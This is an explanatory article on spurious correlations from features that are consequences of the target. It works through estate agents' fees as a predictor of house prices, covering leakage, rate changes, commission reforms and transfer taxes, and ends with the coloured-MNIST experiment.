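# Spurious correlations from features that are consequences of the target

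## Targets, features and what causes what

An estate agent's fee is usually a percentage of the sale price, so the price causes the fee. A model that receives the fee as an input can estimate the price of a house almost perfectly, but its estimates go wrong when agencies change their percentage. It also can't estimate the price before a sale, because the fee doesn't exist yet.

A model of this kind learns from records of past cases. The target is the quantity it has to predict, here the sale price. Features are the recorded quantities it may use as inputs, such as floor area, postcode, year of construction and the agent's fee. Some features, such as floor area, help to produce the target. A consequence of the target is a feature whose value the target wholly or partly produces. The agent's fee is entirely a consequence of the price. Researchers also call such a feature anticausal, because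 a prediction from it runs from effect to cause. A table of past sales doesn't show which features are causes and which are consequences. Floor area and fee are both columns of numbers, and both correlate with price, meaning that high values of one tend to come with high values of the other.

### Arrows and structural equations

A causal diagram records what the table leaves out. For the house it is a chain, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

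size → price → fee

Structural equations give the same information in more detail, with one line for each variable that has a cause in the diagram:

price ← value of the floor area + noise

fee ← rate × price

"Noise" stands for everything else that affects the price, such as a good view or an impatient seller. The arrow replaces the equals sign to show which side causes the other. The second line can be rearranged as price = fee ÷ rate, which is correct for every completed sale but doesn't describe what would happen if the fee were changed. If the agency waives its fee after the sale, the price stays the same, whereas if the buyer and seller had agreed on a higher price, the fee would have been higher too. Setting one variable by hand while leaving the other equations unchanged is called an intervention, and it is the usual test of which way an arrow points.

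The causal direction between a target and its features is not always obvious. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats a reviewer's sentiment as the cause of the words in the review. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) treats the words as the cause of the label, because an annotator has to read the text before labelling it, but concedes that the distinction is "somewhat vexed". The direction depends largely on how the label was produced. A star rating from the reviewer and a label from a hired reader are different targets with different causes.

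A mechanism is the rule or process that determines one variable's value from others, and each structural equation describes one mechanism. An environment is a setting that data come from, such as a country, a hospital or a time period. Each environment has its own distribution, which is how often each value and combination of values occurs. A distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

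Mechanisms make shifts easier to describe. Knowledge of the causal diagram, as *Feature salience* (2026) points out, gives a natural way to split the joint distribution of features and target into factors, one per mechanism. For the house:

P(size, price, fee) = P(size) × P(price | size) × P(fee | price)

Here P(a | b) means the distribution of a among cases with a given value of b. A new fee schedule changes the last factor but not the other two. Eisenstein cites a general version of this idea, the principle of sparse mechanism shift. Under this principle, complex systems usually consist of smaller independent parts, and a change of setting affects only a few of them at a time.

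A model that predicts price from fee must estimate P(price | fee), which is not among the factors. By Bayes' theorem it is proportional to P(fee | price) × P(price), so it can change when either the fee schedule or the mix of cheap and expensive houses changes. If the fee is an exact percentage of the price, the mix has no effect, because the fee determines the price. When the feature does not determine the target exactly, as with a symptom that only some patients show, a change in the mix can change the best prediction even though the mechanism from target to feature stays the same (the literature calls this label shift).

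### How training weighs a feature

The simplest way to fit a model to such records is least squares. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the fitting procedure picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared difference between predictions and true values. Empirical risk minimization, the usual way to train almost any model, generalizes this to any chosen measure of error and picks the model with the lowest average error over all the pooled training data. Neither procedure uses the causal diagram.

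*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with the same structure as the house chain. A cause X₁ has variance σ² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The target Y equals X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². The consequence X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Least squares on both features gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. With σ² = 10, that is about 0.09 for the cause and 0.91 for the consequence. The consequence gets ten times the weight because the noise between it and the target has a tenth of the variance of the noise between the cause and the target. On the training data, the average squared error is 10 with X₁ alone and about 0.91 with both features.

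Larger models behave similarly. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models tend to learn shortcuts, which are rules based on features irrelevant to the intended task, when the relevant features are noisier.

The fitted rule does worse in an environment where something has replaced the equation for X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues give an extreme example, in which X₂ equals one million in every case. The rule would then predict roughly 909,000 whatever the true value of Y. A rule that uses X₁ alone would do no worse than before. A rule that is optimal in every environment at once is called an invariant predictor.

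The usual test does not reveal this. Developers commonly shuffle their records at random, train on one part and test on the rest, so both parts contain the same mixture of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues describe shuffling as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". It discards the information about which environment each record came from, and with it the evidence that a relationship varies between environments.

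When the target has two values, such as ill and healthy, researchers often score a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three ill patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends on the data used to test the model, and a model that ranks patients by a consequence of their illness can score close to 1 in one hospital and near 0.5 in another.

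### Correlation without a cause

A feature can correlate with the target without causing it. Sometimes the correlation is due to chance, in which case it will usually disappear in a larger sample. Otherwise, there are three main ways it can arise.

A feature and the target may be correlated because they share a cause. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Moneda, 2021) gives the classic example of ice cream and crime. On hot days people buy more ice cream and spend more time in public spaces, where more crime takes place. Ice cream sales would help a model predict the crime rate, even though neither affects the other.

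Sample selection can create a correlation that does not exist in the wider world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a collection in which photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature and photographs of landbirds do not. A model can classify these birds by detecting the signature, but the signature does not help it classify birds outside the collection.

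The feature may also be a consequence of the target. An infection causes a fever, so a thermometer reading helps detect the infection, though cooling the patient does not cure it.

A consequence of the target changes when the target changes, whereas a feature that only shares a common cause with it does not. Curing an infection ends the fever, but preventing crimes would not change ice cream sales, which correlate with crime because both rise in hot weather. Because a consequence responds to the target, it also reflects whatever affected the target, including causes that a list would probably omit, and so it can predict the target very well. For example, an estate agent's fee based on a house's sale price reflects the floor area, the view and the seller's impatience, since all of them affected the price.

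The survey uses a chain A → B → C to argue that common causes are not the only problem, since predicting B from C is unreliable once somebody intervenes on B. This is not true of the fee. If a government fixed house prices (B) by decree, agents would still charge their percentage, and the fee (C) would still reveal the price. An intervention on the fee itself, or on the rule that produces it, would break the prediction. According to *Feature salience*, a change in the distribution of any variable that a model uses can harm its performance on new data, whether the variable is a cause of the target, a consequence of it, or linked to it through something else.

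### Two meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians were the first to call correlations "spurious". Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, used the word in the 1890s for correlations that arise from how someone handles the figures. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses bones as an example. Suppose someone groups measurements of three bones in threes at random, so that no real relation survives, and then divides the first and second by the third. The two ratios will correlate because a large third bone makes both small. The correlation will be about 0.5 if all three bones are equally variable in relative terms. Pearson extended the term to correlations that come from mixing unlike groups. Such a correlation "may properly be called spurious", according to a passage quoted in *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

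*Spurious Correlation* (Simon, 1954) uses causation to distinguish genuine correlations from spurious ones. Finding out whether a correlation is genuine requires placing the two variables in a wider system with further variables and equations. The correlation is genuine if the two are causally related in that system. By this standard, the correlation between price and fee is genuine, because price causes fee under the contract with the agent.

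In machine learning, "spurious" took on another meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues apply it to any correlation that they do not expect to hold in the future as it has in the past. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines the objections to spurious correlations in 287 machine learning papers. The most common was a failure to generalise to new data (44% of the papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), harmfulness (28%) and a lack of resemblance to human judgement (18%). Only 4% appealed to causality. A paper could count under several headings. The statistical and machine learning senses are sometimes mixed. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) says that spurious features are so called because their correlations tend to change with the data, and soon afterwards gives the statistical definition,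 "correlations that do not imply causation".

A correlation can be spurious in either sense without being spurious in the other. Bell and Wang give the example of the height of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects both, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to use for prediction. The fee is the reverse case, because its causal link is real but the next revision of the fee schedule may alter it.

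Eisenstein offers a way to reconcile them. Features that do not cause the label are inherently unlikely to be robust, because the frequencies that link them to the label tend to change from one setting to the next, so non-causal features will mostly be unreliable ones and vice versa. This works for the fee if "causal" means that the feature acts on the target, since changing the fee on a completed sale does not alter the price, but it fails under Simon's test, which counts a causal relation in either direction. For features that are consequences of the target, much of the dispute comes from using "causal" in these two senses without saying which is meant.

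*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies features of a text by intervention, asking whether changing the feature would change the label and whether adding it would produce the label. The word "not" passes only the first test, because a reader needs it to judge a sentence but cannot judge the sentence by it alone. A film's title in a review fails both tests, so the scheme classes it as irrelevant. The fee would also fail both and be classed as irrelevant, even though it predicts the price better than any other column.

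Arjovsky and colleagues' sense is more useful for prediction, so from here on "spurious" means a correlation that is not expected to hold in use as it held in training. Whether a correlation is spurious in this sense depends on where the model will be used. No model can generalise to every conceivable distribution, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which ones they have in mind. The correlation between fee and price is spurious for a model that will be moved between countries with different rates, but it may be sound for one used only in a country where the law fixes a single rate.

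### Leakage and instability

A real correlation may still be useless for prediction because of leakage or instability. Leakage means training or testing a model with information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. With instability, the feature's value is available, but the mechanism behind it has changed since training.

Leakage can occur even when the relationship between a feature and the target is perfectly stable. Suppose a model predicts whether a flight will arrive late, and one of its features is the number of minutes by which the flight was late. This feature determines the target by definition, so the relationship holds at every airport and in every season. But the number is known only after the flight lands, when nobody needs the forecast. Similarly, a fee set by law as a percentage of a house's sale price is no use to an owner who wants a valuation before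 putting the house on the market, because the fee isn't known until the house is sold.

A model can be unstable without leakage. Suppose a tax office receives agents' accounts and uses the fees in them to estimate sale prices that buyers failed to declare. The sales are over and the fees are on file, so the model uses no information from the future. But it will stop working if agencies change their rate, or if the office applies it to a region where agents charge a flat sum.

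Features that are not consequences of the target can also have unstable correlations with it, as a medical case recounted by Bell and Wang shows. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, and found that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. Technicians in different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position carried information about how common the disease was at each site. The token is in the picture before anyone makes a diagnosis, which rules out leakage. But the pattern need not hold at a fourth hospital, where technicians may place the token differently and the rate of pneumonia may differ.

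In practice the two faults often occur together, and one can be mistaken for the other. A valuation service might train its model on completed sales and then run it on houses that have just come onto the market. The fee column is empty for these houses, and many programs fill an empty cell with a zero or an average. If the program uses zero, "fee ← rate × price" in the structural equations becomes "fee ← 0", and a model that relies heavily on the fee will predict a price near zero even for a mansion. The developers may conclude that the market has changed, when the actual problem is that the fee doesn't exist until the house is sold.

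Leakage and instability take different evidence to detect. For leakage, it is often enough to compare when each column's value is created with when the prediction is made. Dates don't help detect instability. For example, a tax office whose records cover one year and one fee rate cannot learn from them what the fee would reveal under another rate. It needs records from a second environment or someone who knows how agents set their fees.

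## Agency fees and house prices

A model can estimate a house's sale price from features that helped to produce it, such as size and location, or from the agent's fee, which is a consequence of it. The first estimate has errors when the records leave out something that affected the price, such as a good view, and the second when the fee departs from the usual percentage, such as when the agent gives a friend a discount. Ordinary training gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller errors, which is the one based on the fee where agents keep closely to their percentage.

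### Combining the two estimates

Suppose that size and location give an estimate m for a house, and that the actual price Y differs from it by some noise u:

Y = m + u

Call the standard deviation of this noise σ. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it measures the size of a typical miss. The agent then charges a rate r, again with some noise, v, whose standard deviation is τ:

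F = rY + v

Both kinds of noise average zero, and neither depends on the other or on m.

Dividing the fee by the rate gives a second estimate of the price, F/r = Y + v/r, with a typical error of τ/r. Because the rate is small, dividing by it magnifies the noise. At a rate of 5.5%, a one-dollar discount on the fee lowers this estimate by about 18 dollars.

A weighted average of the two estimates has the form

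(1 − w)m + wF/r

The weights add up to one so that the prediction is right on average. The first estimate misses the price by −u and the second by v/r, so the average misses by −(1 − w)u + wv/r. The two noises are independent, which means that their variances simply add:

error variance = (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²/r²

The best w makes this as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero:

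−2(1 − w)σ² + 2wτ²/r² = 0

Solving for w gives

w = r²σ²/(r²σ² + τ²)

The weight w is the fee's share of the total precision, where precision is one divided by the variance. The estimate from size and location has precision 1/σ², and the estimate from the fee has precision r²/τ². If both noise terms are normally distributed, no other way of using m and F has a lower average squared error. For other distributions, this is still the best weighted sum.

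At the best w, the error variance simplifies to σ²(1 − w). When r = 1 and τ = 1, the weights equal those in Arjovsky and colleagues' example of a cause and a consequence.

Nobody has to supply the rate. Given enough past sales, least squares fits a coefficient of 1 − w for m and w/r for the fee. The second coefficient therefore includes the old rate, though few people would look for it there.

As τ falls to zero, w rises to 1 and the prediction becomes F/r. The size and location of the house still cause the price, but they add nothing to the prediction once the exact fee is known.

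### The example in numbers

These figures are illustrative, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Size and location predict a price of m = 400 for a house, with a typical error of σ = 60. Agents charge r = 5.5% of the sale price, with noise of τ = 1, so a house that sells for exactly 400 brings a fee of about 22. This is close to the consultancy Alloy Advisors' estimate of $23,000 in commissions on a $400,000 resale, which Han (2026) reports in *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms*.

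The weight and the typical error follow in three steps:

r²σ² = (0.055 × 60)² = 3.3² = 10.89

w = 10.89/(10.89 + 1) ≈ 0.916

typical error = 60 × √(1 − 0.916) ≈ 17.4

Including the fee cuts the typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error, from 60 to about 17. Suppose this house has a fine view, which the other columns omit, and the view raises its price to 460. The estimate from size and location stays at 400, but the fee rises to 25.3, and the prediction is 0.084 × 400 + 0.916 × 460, or about 455.

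Noise of 1 on a fee of 22 means that rates vary between sales with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, since 0.25% of 400 is 1. Real rates can vary more than this. Dickerson (2026), in *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions*, reports on a July survey of 500 Americans who had sold a home within the past two years. Of those who used an agent, 33% asked for a lower rate, and 93% of those who asked got one. Of those who got a lower rate, 90% saved at least half a percentage point and 45% saved at least a full point. So roughly 14% of these sellers cut the rate by between half a point and a point, and another 14% by a point or more. Even if every cut was the smallest in its range and all agents started from the same rate, the standard deviation would be about 0.36 points, or 1.4 on a house of 400. That lowers w to about 0.84 and raises the typical error to about 24,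 still far below 60.

In other markets there is almost no noise. Grochulski and Wang (2025), in *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying*, examined 2.58 million homes listed for sale around Houston between 1997 and 2019. In 96.5% of the listings, the seller offered the buyer's agent exactly 3% of the price. Some buyers may have got part of this back as a rebate, but in a survey cited in the paper, fewer than 6% of agents said they offered cash rebates.

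Only the noise varies in the next table. The last column shows what happens if the rate falls from 5.5% to 4.5% and the model is not retrained.

| Noise in the fee (τ) | Weight on the fee (w) | Weight on size and location | Typical error at 5.5% | Typical error at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.084 | 17.4 | 70.3 |
| 3.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 42.4 | 59.0 |
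| 10 | 0.098 | 0.902 | 57.0 | 58.4 |

The model's error is lowest at the old rate and highest at the new one when agents charge exactly their percentage, because training then gives the fee the most weight. If the fee is very noisy, training gives it little weight, and a change of rate adds little error.

### When agents charge a different rate

Suppose that agents move to a new rate, and let k be the new rate divided by the old one. The fee becomes krY + v, but the model still applies the old coefficients. Its prediction is (1 − w)m + wkY + wv/r. Subtracting the true price, m + u, leaves an error with three parts:

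error = −w(1 − k)m − (1 − wk)u + wv/r

The first part is the same for every house with the same m, so it does not average out over many sales. The second comes from the noise in the price and the third from the noise in the fee.

At a new rate of 4.5%, k = 0.045/0.055 ≈ 0.818. For houses with m = 400, the three parts are:

- 0.916 × 0.182 × 400 ≈ 66.6, always an underestimate
- (1 − 0.916 × 0.818) × 60 ≈ 15.0
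- 0.916 × 1/0.055 ≈ 16.7

Their squares add up to about 4,940, and the square root of that is about 70. A model without the fee has a typical error of 60 under either rate, so including the fee makes predictions worse when the rate is 4.5%.

Setting the sum of squares equal to 60² gives two break-even rates, about 4.66% and about 6.4%. There is an upper one because a higher rate makes the model overestimate. Between the two, even a model with an outdated rate does better with the fee than without it. These limits apply to houses with an estimate near 400. For more expensive houses they are closer to 5.5%, because the first part of the error grows with m.

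Outside this range, the predictions soon become badly wrong. At a fee rate of 1.5%, a house that sells for 400 brings a fee of 6. Dividing this fee by the old rate gives 109, and the prediction is 0.084 × 400 + 0.916 × 109, or about 134.

If every agent charges a flat fee of 5, the fee no longer depends on the sale price, and the model predicts 0.084m + 83. For a house that size and location put at m = 200, it predicts about 100, and for one at 800, about 151. The predictions lose nearly all of the difference between the two houses, even though the data still includes size and location.

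| What agents charge | Fee on a house sold for 400 | Prediction for that house | Typical error, old model | Typical error, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 | 433 | 37 | 16 |
| 5.5% | 22 | 400 | 17 | 17 |
| 5% | 20 | 367 | 39 | 19 |
| 4.5% | 18 | 333 | 70 | 21 |
| 1.5% | 6 | 134 | 271 | 45 |
| Flat fee of 5 | 5 | 117 | 289 | 60 |

The last column shows the error of a model retrained on sales under the new arrangement. At 4.5% its error is 21, against 70 for the old model. The fee is still informative at that rate, and most of the old model's error comes from dividing the fee by the wrong rate. At 1.5% the retrained model does less well, because noise of 1 matters more when the whole fee is 6. A flat fee carries no information about price, and retraining brings the error back to 60.

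### Why a random split reveals none of this

Suppose a developer shuffles 10,000 completed sales, all with fee rates close to 5.5%, then trains a model on 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. Both parts have the same r and τ, so the test error will be about 17 with the fee and about 60 without it. A developer who chooses features by test error will therefore keep the fee.

The test accurately estimates the error on further sales from the same source. A larger sample or repeated shuffles would only make the figure of 17 more precise. They would not help estimate the error at 4.5%, because that error depends on k, and k equals 1 throughout the data.

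Variety in the records is no cure if shuffling spreads it evenly. Suppose that half the sales were at 5.5% and half at 4.5%, with no column to show which. For houses with m = 400, the average fee is then 20. The variance of the fee is about 14.1, of which 9.1 comes from differences in price, 4 from the mixture of rates and 1 from the noise v. The covariance of price and fee, a measure of how far they move together, is 0.05 × 60² = 180. Dividing it by the variance of the fee gives the slope of the best line:

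prediction = 400 + 12.8 × (F − 20)

The line's typical error is about 36 in both the training set and the test set, so the fee still looks useful. But at a fee rate of 1.5%, which appears in neither set, the same line predicts a price of about 221 for a house priced at 400. Comparing markets instead of pooling them can expose the problem.

The split also hides the leakage, because every record in both parts is a completed sale with a fee. A newly listed house has no fee yet. If its estimate from size and location, m, is 400, filling the empty fee cell with zero gives a prediction of 0.084 × 400, or about 34. Filling the cell with the average fee of 22 adds the same amount to every prediction, so houses with m of 200 and 800 get predictions of about 383 and 434. It is better to use m alone and accept a typical error of 60.

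### Real commission rates

The rate of 5.5% is realistic for the United States. *Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) puts the total commission on a typical American sale at between 5% and 6%, and *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of about 5.5% for 2023. The seller has traditionally paid the whole commission, which the seller's and buyer's agents split.

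Commission rates differ between countries by more than the worked example requires. *How not to Reduce Commission Rates of Real Estate Agents* (Stoll, 2023) lists customary total rates, collected from local websites, of 1.25% in the Netherlands, 1.5% in Britain, 5.5% in Germany and 6% in the United States. These are not averages over recorded sales, but the gaps are so wide that this doesn't matter much here. At the Dutch rate, the fee on a house sold for 400 is 5, so the American model would predict a price of about 117. Rates also change over time within a country. In Sweden, the customary rate fell from 5% in 2002 to 1.5% in 2022.

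Within the United States, the usual commission rate depends on local custom. In *Commissions and Omissions*, Banerjee and Paciorek (2025) studied the rates that sellers advertised to buyers' agents in a large national set of listings. The average fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7%. Individual rates cluster at round numbers, and the most common rate in 2022 was still 3%. In the New York area, however, the median and the most common rate were both 2%. A model that learned from Houston data to divide the buyer's agent's fee by 3% would price most New York houses about a third too low.

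Some agents charge flat fees. Wamsley (2025), in *Homebuyers and sellers say agents' cuts are too big*, describes a buyer in Georgia who paid an agent $10,000 instead of the usual $24,000. A model trained on fees at the usual percentage would predict about 42% of the house's real price. According to Stoll, one online agency in the Netherlands offers sellers its full service for €1,950.

A second case in Wamsley's article shows why it matters which amount the column records. A buyer paid $10.2 million for a house in Atherton, California, through the flat-fee brokerage ShopProp. The usual 2.5% commission for the buyer's agent came to $255,000, but ShopProp kept only its $7,995 fee and rebated $247,000 to the buyer. If the column holds the commission before the rebate, dividing it by 2.5% gives the exact price, but if it holds the fee ShopProp kept, the result is about $320,000.

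The rate also tends to fall as the price rises. Redfin's *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* (2025) gives average rates for buyers' agents in the third quarter of 2025: 2.52% on homes under $500,000, 2.32% on those from $500,000 to $999,999, and 2.22% on those of $1 million or more. A model that had learned the 2.52% rate would estimate the price of a $1.5 million house with a 2.22% fee at about $1.32 million. A more flexible model could learn a separate rate for each price band, but its accuracy would then depend on all three rates staying the same.

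### Two reforms

In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main American trade body for estate agents, agreed to settle lawsuits in which home sellers accused it of keeping commissions high. The settlement's new rules took effect on August 17, 2024. As Banerjee and Paciorek explain, sellers' agents may no longer advertise a payment to the buyer's agent in the shared databases where agents list homes. Sellers no longer have to pay both agents, and buyers must sign an agreement setting out their own agent's pay. The rules will probably stand, because a federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*).

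Average rates have barely moved, although this looks like the kind of event that would ruin a model trained on fees. Redfin's figure for buyers' agents was 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.42% a year later. For both agents together, Nicastro (2026), in *Is a 6% Real Estate Commission Still Standard in 2026?*, gives 5.32% in 2024 and 5.70% in a survey of 533 agents in February 2026. The survey comes from Clever, which earns money by referring sellers to cheaper agents, and it asked Clever's own partner agents what they saw in their markets, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Still, it shows a rise, as Redfin's figures do. In December 2026, Ostrowski (2026), in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money*, was still explaining why the savings had not come.

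One likely reason is that low rates put sellers at a disadvantage. Barry and colleagues found that listings with low commissions for the buyer's agent got fewer views on Redfin. They attribute this to agents leaving such homes out of the selections they send clients. The listings with the lowest commissions took 33% longer to sell. A seller who knows this has good reason to offer the going rate.

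Changing the fee rate from 5.5% to either 5.32% or 5.70% raises the example model's typical error from 17 to about 22. A careful developer who trained on sales before August 2024 and tested on later ones, instead of splitting them at random, would have found only this small increase in error and might have concluded that the fee was safe to use. A test on later data can detect only changes that had happened by the time the data was collected.

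In Germany, by contrast, a modest reform had a large effect. Until late 2020, most German sellers made the buyer pay the whole commission. A new law required sellers who hire an agent to pay at least half, which was meant to make them bargain harder. Stoll studied half a million listings from before and after the change and found that total rates rose "almost overnight". In regions where buyers had paid 4% or 5%, many agents began to charge each side 3%, for a total of 6%.

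In a region where the rate had been 4%, with σ = 60 and τ = 1 as before but now in thousands of euros, the weight on the fee is 0.04² × 60²/(0.04² × 60² + 1) = 5.76/6.76, or about 0.85. After the reform, the total fee on a house sold for 400 is 24 instead of 16, and a model that uses the total fee would predict a price of about 570. If the column holds only the buyer's payment, the figure falls from 16 to 12, and the prediction is about 315. The same reform can therefore lead to overestimates or underestimates, depending on which payment the records contain.

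### The rate can affect the price

The amount of the fee is a consequence of the price, but the rate may also affect the price. Seller and agent usually agree on the rate before the house goes on the market, and buyers and sellers may take it into account when they bargain. If they do, the causal diagram has arrows from price to amount, from rate to amount, and from rate to price.

Economists disagree about whether lower agency fees raise or lower house prices. Buchak and colleagues modeled a housing market in which people buy homes, live in them and later sell them. In this model, lower fees let sellers keep more of each sale, so they can accept a lower price to sell sooner. But a house that will be cheaper to resell is also worth more to own, which makes buyers willing to pay more and sellers willing to wait. The second effect is stronger. In the first version of the paper, as Columbia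 Business School reported, cutting the fee from 6% to 5% raised prices by 2.3%, and cutting it to 4% raised them by 4.8%. The October 2025 revision roughly halves both figures, to 1.25% and 2.5%.

Grochulski and Wang reach the opposite conclusion. In their model the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the seller accepts as long as the sum left after commissions reaches some minimum z. If S and B are the rates of the seller's agent and the buyer's agent, the price is

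price = z/(1 − S − B)

With both rates at 3%, the price is z/0.94. If the buyer's agent takes 2% instead, it is z/0.95, which is about 1.1% lower.

The disagreement is about who gains when selling becomes cheaper. Buchak and colleagues say that models like the second one leave out resale, and that resale pushes prices up. Grochulski and Wang reply that in a market where buyers hold all the bargaining power, a future seller would keep none of the savings, so the prospect of reselling adds nothing to a house's value. They think the two models describe different markets. Neither group measured how prices changed after the settlement, and the settlement has not been much of a test because average rates hardly changed.

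The dispute matters little for the valuation model. If the rate falls from 5.5% to 4.5% and these estimates for a one-point cut apply, a house that would have sold for 400 sells for about 396 according to Grochulski and Wang's formula, 405 according to the revised estimate of Buchak and colleagues, and 409 according to their original one. The old model underestimates the price by 66 to 69 in all three cases. The error from using the wrong divisor is at least seven times as large as the error from ignoring the rate's effect on the price.

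Sale prices can depend on who pays the agents as well as on the fee rates. In the model of Buchak and colleagues, having the buyer instead of the seller pay the buyer's agent's 3% fee lowers the sale price by about 2.5%, because buyers offer less when they must also pay an agent. The total cost of acquiring the house is almost the same, but the target column now includes less of it.

The expected price also affects the rate. In the survey that Dickerson reports, 27% of sellers said that the high value of their home had helped them negotiate a lower rate. Banerjee and Paciorek found that rates fall by roughly 0.2 percentage points for a doubling of house prices. A model that receives the rate as a feature will therefore pick up a mixture of the rate's effect on the price and the expected price's effect on the rate.

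A seller who wants a valuation usually knows the agency's rate or can ask for it, but the fee amount does not exist yet. The rate alone predicts the price only weakly, but using it involves no leakage. With both columns, a model could recover the price of any completed sale by dividing the amount by the rate. A simple weighted sum could do the same with logarithms, since log price = log amount − log rate. Adding the rate column therefore keeps the model accurate on completed sales when the rate changes, but does not remove the leakage.

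### Recovering past prices from a tax

Dividing a payment by its rate is sometimes the right way to find a price. Some American states do not require disclosure of house sale prices, but many places tax property transfers at a fixed percentage of the price and record the tax with the deed. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Disclosure of home sales price information varies from state to state* quotes an expert who says people can use such taxes to "back into the sale price". The article gives Rhode Island's tax as $4 per $1,000, so a deed there with $1,200 in tax stamps implies a price of $300,000.

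Public offices explain how to calculate a property's sale price from its transfer tax. The Westchester County Clerk's *Property Sales Prices*, from a county just north of New York City, gives the price as the tax divided by 0.004 for purchases after May 1, 1983, and by 0.0011 for earlier ones. A $1,500 tax on a 1995 sale means a price of about $375,000.

This is the same calculation as F/r, and the tax is a consequence of the price, just as the agent's fee is. The calculation is legitimate here because the target is a past price, so the tax is already on record when someone does the division, and because that person looks up the rate that applied on the date of the deed. A trained model instead applies the rate that prevailed in its training data.

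The second condition matters a great deal. A Westchester house sold for $100,000 in 1982 would have been taxed $110, and dividing that by the later rate gives a price of $27,500. Florida has changed its rate more often. The Polk County Property Appraiser's *Convert Documentary Stamps to Sales Price* (2025) lists nine successive rates, from 10 cents per $100 in 1931 to 70 cents since August 1992. A tax of $1,260 corresponds to a price of $180,000 at the current rate, but to about $229,000 at the 1990 rate of 55 cents.

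A model trained on Florida deeds from all these periods, without their dates, would fit a compromise between the nine rates and misprice most of the houses. With the date and the table of rates, dividing the tax by the rate gives the price without any training. The remaining error comes mainly from the records, and the division can magnify it. At Westchester's rate of 0.4%, a one-dollar error in the tax changes the calculated price by $250.

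The same method works for agents' fees if the contracts survive. An heir who finds an old invoice for $16,500 and an agreement at 5.5% can work out that the house sold for $300,000. Without the agreement, the heir has to guess the rate from local custom. Custom would be a good guide to the buyer's agent's share in Houston, where almost every seller offered 3%, but a poor guide in Germany around the end of 2020.

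Prices recovered in this way can also serve as targets for a valuation model. A county that never published sale prices could reconstruct 20 years of them from its deeds and train a model to predict them from size and location. The developers would have to remove the tax from the features. Otherwise, the model would learn to divide the tax by 0.004, the same calculation that produced the targets, and its test error would be close to zero.

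## How a neural network comes to rely on colour

A developer who models house prices can see the fee column and delete it, but a model that classifies pictures receives only pixels, and a consequence of the target may be mixed in with the rest of the image. Most such models are neural networks. A network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers to produce a score for each possible answer. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average error on the training pictures, so it is a form of empirical risk minimization.

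### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a set of pictures in which one feature was a consequence of the target by design, as a test for their own method, invariant risk minimization. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and processed each image in three steps:

1. They gave it a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
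2. They flipped that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. They coloured the digit according to the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colours in a fixed proportion of cases.

The causal diagram is digit → label → colour, which has the same structure as size → price → fee. Only the mechanism from label to colour differs between environments. The researchers swapped the colours in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment, so colour agrees with the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time, respectively.

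Networks trained in the ordinary way on both training environments together classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images correctly, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would have scored 50%. Networks given the same images in grey scored 73.5% on the training images and 73.0% on the test images, close to the 75% that perfect digit recognition would give.

### Why the best rule follows colour

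The digit matches the final label in 75% of images, which is odds of 3 to 1. Colour matches it in 85% of the training images if the two environments are the same size, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1. The colour depends on the label alone, so whether it matches has nothing to do with whether the digit does. That gives these counts for 10,000 images:

| What matches the final label | Training images | Test images |
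|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 6,375 | 750 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 250 |
| Digit only | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Neither | 375 | 2,250 |

Digit and colour point to different labels in 3,250 of the training images, and colour is right in 2,125 of these, or 65%. The rule with the fewest training errors therefore always predicts the label that colour points to. The digit affects only how confident the rule should be, which is 94% when digit and colour agree and 65% when they don't. In the test environment, the same rule is right 10% of the time. Even when digit and colour agree and the rule is 94% confident, it is right in only a quarter of cases.

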